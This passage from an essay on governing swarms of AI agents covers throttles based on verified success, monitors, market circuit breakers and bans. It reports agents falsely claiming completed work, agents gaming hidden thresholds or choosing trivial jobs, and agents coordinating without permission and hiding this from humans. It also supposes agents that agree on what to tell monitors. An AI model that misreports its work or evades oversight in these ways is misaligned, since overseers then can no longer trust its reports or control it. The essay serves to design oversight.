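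So far the service has kept completing ten jobs a second however many agents arrive. Many services do worse under overload, as the internet did in 1986. Suppose each start above ten a second costs the service one completed job. Starts and successes then settle at about 11.1 and 8.9 a second, as long as successes come back within about 65 seconds. If they take longer, the launcher is responding to conditions that have already changed, and the start rate keeps swinging between about 9 and 12.5 a second.

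Models of ants have the same problem. *Delay-Induced Hopf Bifurcation and Entropy-Based Distributional Uncertainty* analyses scent-trail foraging with delayed feedback. In that model, delay causes a Hopf bifurcation, the point at which a steady state gives way to regular oscillation. Pagliara and colleagues observed that real harvester ants also overshoot early in the day.

### False reports of success

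The throttle depends on A(n) being accurate. If only half of all starts succeed, the start rate should halve every 37 seconds. But if agents falsely report success on another 40% of starts and the launcher accepts those reports, the apparent success rate is 90% and the swarm doubles in under two minutes.

False reports on just over 30% of starts would have been enough. If a share p of starts truly succeeds, the swarm keeps growing once the share of failures reported as successes exceeds

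(0.8 − p) / (1 − p)

For a true success rate of 50%, this is three failures in five. For 70%, it is one in three.

An ant can't come back with a seed it didn't find, but agents often report work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service. The instructions didn't encourage lying, and the files fitted within each model's memory. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

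In 1,140 runs, agents covered every file only 32% of the time. They falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of runs, did not mention the files they had skipped in 19%, and admitted skipping files in 13%. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

If a launcher counted every review as complete unless the agent admitted a gap, it would record a success rate of 87%, above the cut-off, when the true rate was 32%. If it counted only reviews that the agent explicitly called complete, it would record at most 68%, and the swarm would shrink. Requiring an explicit statement is therefore an easy improvement, but the recorded rate could still be up to about twice the true one. The size of the error also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5 admitted a gap in 25% of its runs and GPT-5.6-sol in 3%.

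A smaller share of false reports can matter when a swarm is close to the cut-off. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs in which agents handled customer service requests. Advani counted a failure as a false success if the agent told the customer the work was done, for example that a refund was on its way, when the database showed otherwise. The last column adds these false successes to the true ones.

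| Type of request | True success rate | Share of failures that were false successes | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 88% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecoms | 89% | 3% | 89% |

With a cut-off of 80%, a launcher that relied on the agents' own reports would expand the airline and retail swarms when it should shrink them. In the telecoms tasks, a simulated customer could check the result independently, which may be why agents rarely made false claims there. But the tasks differed in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests of this kind to isolate the cause.

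Another language model may be a poor checker. Advani asked five models to read what the agents had done and judge whether they had succeeded. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task requirements. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Simple classifiers that only counted words and phrases scored 0.83. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The classifiers could get worse if developers trained agents against them, because the agents might learn to word their false reports differently.

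It is safer to check the thing the agent was supposed to change. A launcher could count a refund when it appears in the database, a repair when it passes tests the agent can't edit, and a proof when a proof checker accepts it. Acceptance by the service shows only that the service had room, and a service can accept and complete a worthless job.

If checking every reported success takes too much work, the launcher could check one in ten, chosen at random, and add 10c for each one that passes. On average this has the same effect as checking them all, and a false report doesn't raise the start rate as long as agents can't tell which reports will be checked. The start rate would be less steady, typically varying by about two starts a second around 12.5.

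Even perfect checks can't ensure that the jobs are worth doing. Suppose agents succeed at half of their real jobs but always succeed at trivial ones, such as correcting a comma. If more than 60% of the jobs they start are trivial, their overall success rate exceeds 80% and the swarm grows without any false reports. Cursor's agents preferred small, safe changes even without such an incentive.

The rule would also stop some of the most valuable swarms. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run worked for 88 hours towards one result, and a launcher dependent on that result would have dropped to its floor rate within minutes. If only 5% of attempts normally succeed, c has to be more than 20 times q, so each success allows more than 20 starts and a few lucky successes can set off a surge. A research swarm would need smaller steps that a program can confirm, like the 60 statements in the Fermat project, but many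 research questions don't divide up so neatly.

### What a monitor would watch

A monitor can also use the launcher's counts. Starts per second and confirmed successes per second show whether the swarm is achieving anything, while a count of busy agents does not. The monitor should also compare confirmed successes with the successes agents report. In the example with false reports, agents report success on 90% of starts and a checker confirms 50%. That gap of 40 percentage points is a warning even when the throttle is working properly.

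The number of active agents needs a separate count. If every job takes the full five minutes, 12.5 starts a second will keep about 3,750 agents active. Agents that never finish add no confirmed successes, so the launcher slows down, but they keep running. The swarm's total computing time would reveal them, along with any agents started outside the launcher.

To see how agents influence one another, a monitor can take a random sample of actions and count those that involve another agent, much as rock ants count encounters. The count is most informative when the agents are supposed to work alone, because the expected number is then zero. If 1% of actions involved another agent's files or messages, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such action.

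A sudden rise in similarity also deserves attention, because agents that all do the same thing may be about to overload a service or may be copying a shortcut. One measure is the chance that two randomly chosen agents are doing the same thing. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents gave a branch the same name, this chance was at least 35%. If the 30 agents had spread evenly over ten names, it would have been 7%. A monitor can estimate the chance from a few hundred random pairs without knowing the size of the swarm. It first needs a baseline, since copies of one model resemble each other even when nothing is wrong.

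These figures would all fit on one screen, however large the swarm. They would help a person decide when to look closer, but wouldn't show what any particular agent was about to do.

### A limit on quantity

A throttle limits how many agents start, but not how much harm each one can do. Suppose one start in 100,000 leads to serious damage. At 12.5 starts a second, this would happen about every two hours, and at the floor of 0.01, about every 116 days. The slower rate is a great improvement if the damage is a corrupted file. But if the damage must never happen, the swarm shouldn't have the means to cause it.

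The throttle also responds to harmful work that succeeds in the same way as it does to good work. If agents were sending fraudulent emails and the checker confirmed that each one had arrived, the swarm would grow. The throttle also limits how often agents start, not how often they act, so a single agent could still flood a queue with 30 requests a second, as Anthropic's agents did. Each agent would need its own limit on requests, and some actions would need individual approval.

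### Markets with circuit breakers

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a much broader system. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, though no single agent has general intelligence. They want such agents to trade services in a controlled market, connected to the open internet only through monitored channels.

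The market would have circuit breakers, automatic measures that slow or halt activity when it crosses a risk threshold. They could activate when transactions between agents increase rapidly or one group takes an unusual share of resources. At first the system might raise prices for the agents concerned or limit their requests. In an emergency it would pause all nonessential activity. Someone would investigate each halt, and full operation would resume only after they had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

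A circuit breaker and the harvester rule respond differently to missing information. If a circuit breaker's detector fails, agents keep running, whereas a launcher following the harvester rule gradually stops launching agents when confirmations stop reaching it. A swarm could use both, with the harvester rule as a throttle for ordinary regulation and a breaker for dangers that don't reduce the success rate.

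Tomašev and colleagues also suggest small taxes on interactions. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per request would have cost the agents that sent Anthropic's queue 2.4 million requests $240, which might have restrained them if it came out of a budget they were trying to preserve. An agent might also have to put up a deposit before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent checker found malice or negligence.

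Some of the best objections are in the paper itself. Agents may learn to stay just below a threshold. If a breaker trips when one agent makes 1,000 transactions a minute, a hundred agents making 990 each can produce 99,000 without tripping it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want thresholds that are hidden and change over time. An agent could find a hidden threshold by trial and error if it stayed fixed. If the agent halved the possible range with each test, ten tests would locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the original range. But some tests would trip the breaker, and the market would tie every agent to a legally identified owner whom investigators could question.

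Hidden thresholds also make work harder for honest agents, which can't know what to avoid. The harvester rule can avoid this problem because its cut-off can be public. Agents gain little from knowing that the cut-off is 80% if they can pass only by succeeding, although they might still choose trivial jobs.

A more basic objection is that the market needs a central system to register identities and enforce halts. People or agents who took control of that system could disable the protections or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say that much of their system remains to be developed. If each service had its own throttle, it would be harder to take control of them all, but nobody could pause everything at once.

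### Rules for shared waters

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that training each agent to behave well isn't enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten keep fishing and bring home the catch. The next time, fewer boats may turn back. Well-behaved agents could similarly lose out to agents that ignore warnings, so Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

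The proposed throttle has this weakness if it is voluntary. Suppose agents outside the scheme send the service 30 requests a second and never slow down. The service can accept only ten a second, so no more than a third of starts succeed, even for the first launcher to follow the rule. That is below the launcher's cut-off, so it slows to its minimum rate and leaves the service to agents that ignore the rule. The same thing happened to TCP connections that shared a link with an unresponsive sender. If the service gave each owner an equal turn, the launcher would get its share.

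Vaid's tests, in which a record of accepted cheats led more agents to cheat, also support Bariach and Law's emphasis on surroundings.

Somebody has to have authority over the places where agents operate. A company can set rules for its own servers, but agents on the open internet can move to a service with laxer ones. Bariach and Law borrow Thomas Hobbes's idea of a state of nature, in which people live in distrust because no common power keeps them in check. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, but that would bring back the risk of capture. Setting rules at the services agents can't do without, such as the computers that run the models, avoids some of these problems, because few companies own those computers and governments can regulate them.

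A better environment doesn't replace safer agents either, as Bariach and Law accept. It may absorb many small offences but be unable to absorb a single very large one.

### A ban on large swarms

Davenport wants to outlaw swarms too large for people to follow, with a limit of perhaps ten agents, and also objects to leaving the monitoring to other agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind call ease of monitoring the most important condition for governing shared resources, but admit that the problem of how agents would monitor one another is still unsolved.

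A ban has advantages over a throttle. It doesn't depend on reports of success, so agents can't defeat it by lying about their work. False completion claims are so common that Davenport has good reason to distrust oversight that relies on what agents say. A ban also doesn't require an engineer to choose the right cut-off.

But a limit of ten would have ruled out the Fermat team and the Navier–Stokes run, which Davenport calls "an impressive accomplishment". The number of agents is also a poor guide to danger. Three of Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another's work, while a thousand agents proving separate statements under supervision may do very little harm. A legal limit would also have to define a swarm so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by running a thousand groups of nine agents that all read the same files.

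Another reply is that a ban only restrains people who obey it. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. But this argument applies to every law, and a ban could still stop most of the largest swarms, even if it missed many small ones, because a run that costs millions of dollars needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

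Tying the size of a swarm to the quality of its oversight might address Davenport's concern better. A company that could show fast, independent checks on its agents' work could run more agents. Regulators would then have to judge the checks, which is harder than counting agents.

### Swarms or tribes

Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that ants are the wrong comparison. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as ants do to scent, whereas a tribe has shared knowledge that outlasts its members. According to Morris, people built tribes in three stages. They copied their peers, which created norms, then imitated people with prestige, which created ideals worth sacrificing for, and finally preserved the ways of the past, which created institutions. Morris thinks agents that reason can do the same.

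Morris's main example is an OpenAI incident in July 2026, in which agents coordinated without permission and sent each other stop and veto messages. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that none of these agents alerted a human.

If Morris is right, some lessons from insects don't carry over to AI agents. A bee's stop signal helps the colony, and the beekeeper usually accepts the result. But a group of agents might use stop signals competently to protect a project that its overseers would want to end. Agents that share norms might also agree on what to tell a monitor, which would undermine any measure based on their reports. Morris notes that a few compromised members can lead a swarm astray, but agents that reason about whom to trust may be harder to steer that way. That would weaken the case for controlling them with a few planted members,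 as Pitteri and colleagues did with simulated ants.

Others think the language of tribes and civilizations explains too much. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation of agent swarms "relatively mundane" and says that talk of AI going rogue is really about one specific type of system. The essayist Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilization and security sceptics who see an ordinary computer security failure. This dispute may be hard to settle because the records are too large for human investigators to read in full.

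Models learn from human writing, which is full of votes, vetoes and appeals to the common good, so agents could reproduce these forms without anything like the loyalty that holds a human tribe together. To test this, researchers could replace some members of a group partway through a task and change the instructions of the rest. The norms would be more like an ant colony's scent trail than a culture if they disappeared along with the messages that stated them.

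Whether agents behave like a swarm or a tribe matters less for a throttle than for a monitor. Both kinds of group need computing time and access to services, and a launcher that agents can't alter limits both in the same way. In several tests, LLM agents also behaved more like a crowd than a tribe. Ezaki and colleagues' agents, for example, all changed roads together. But a group that can discuss the launcher can also look for another way to start agents, a risk that ant colonies don't present.
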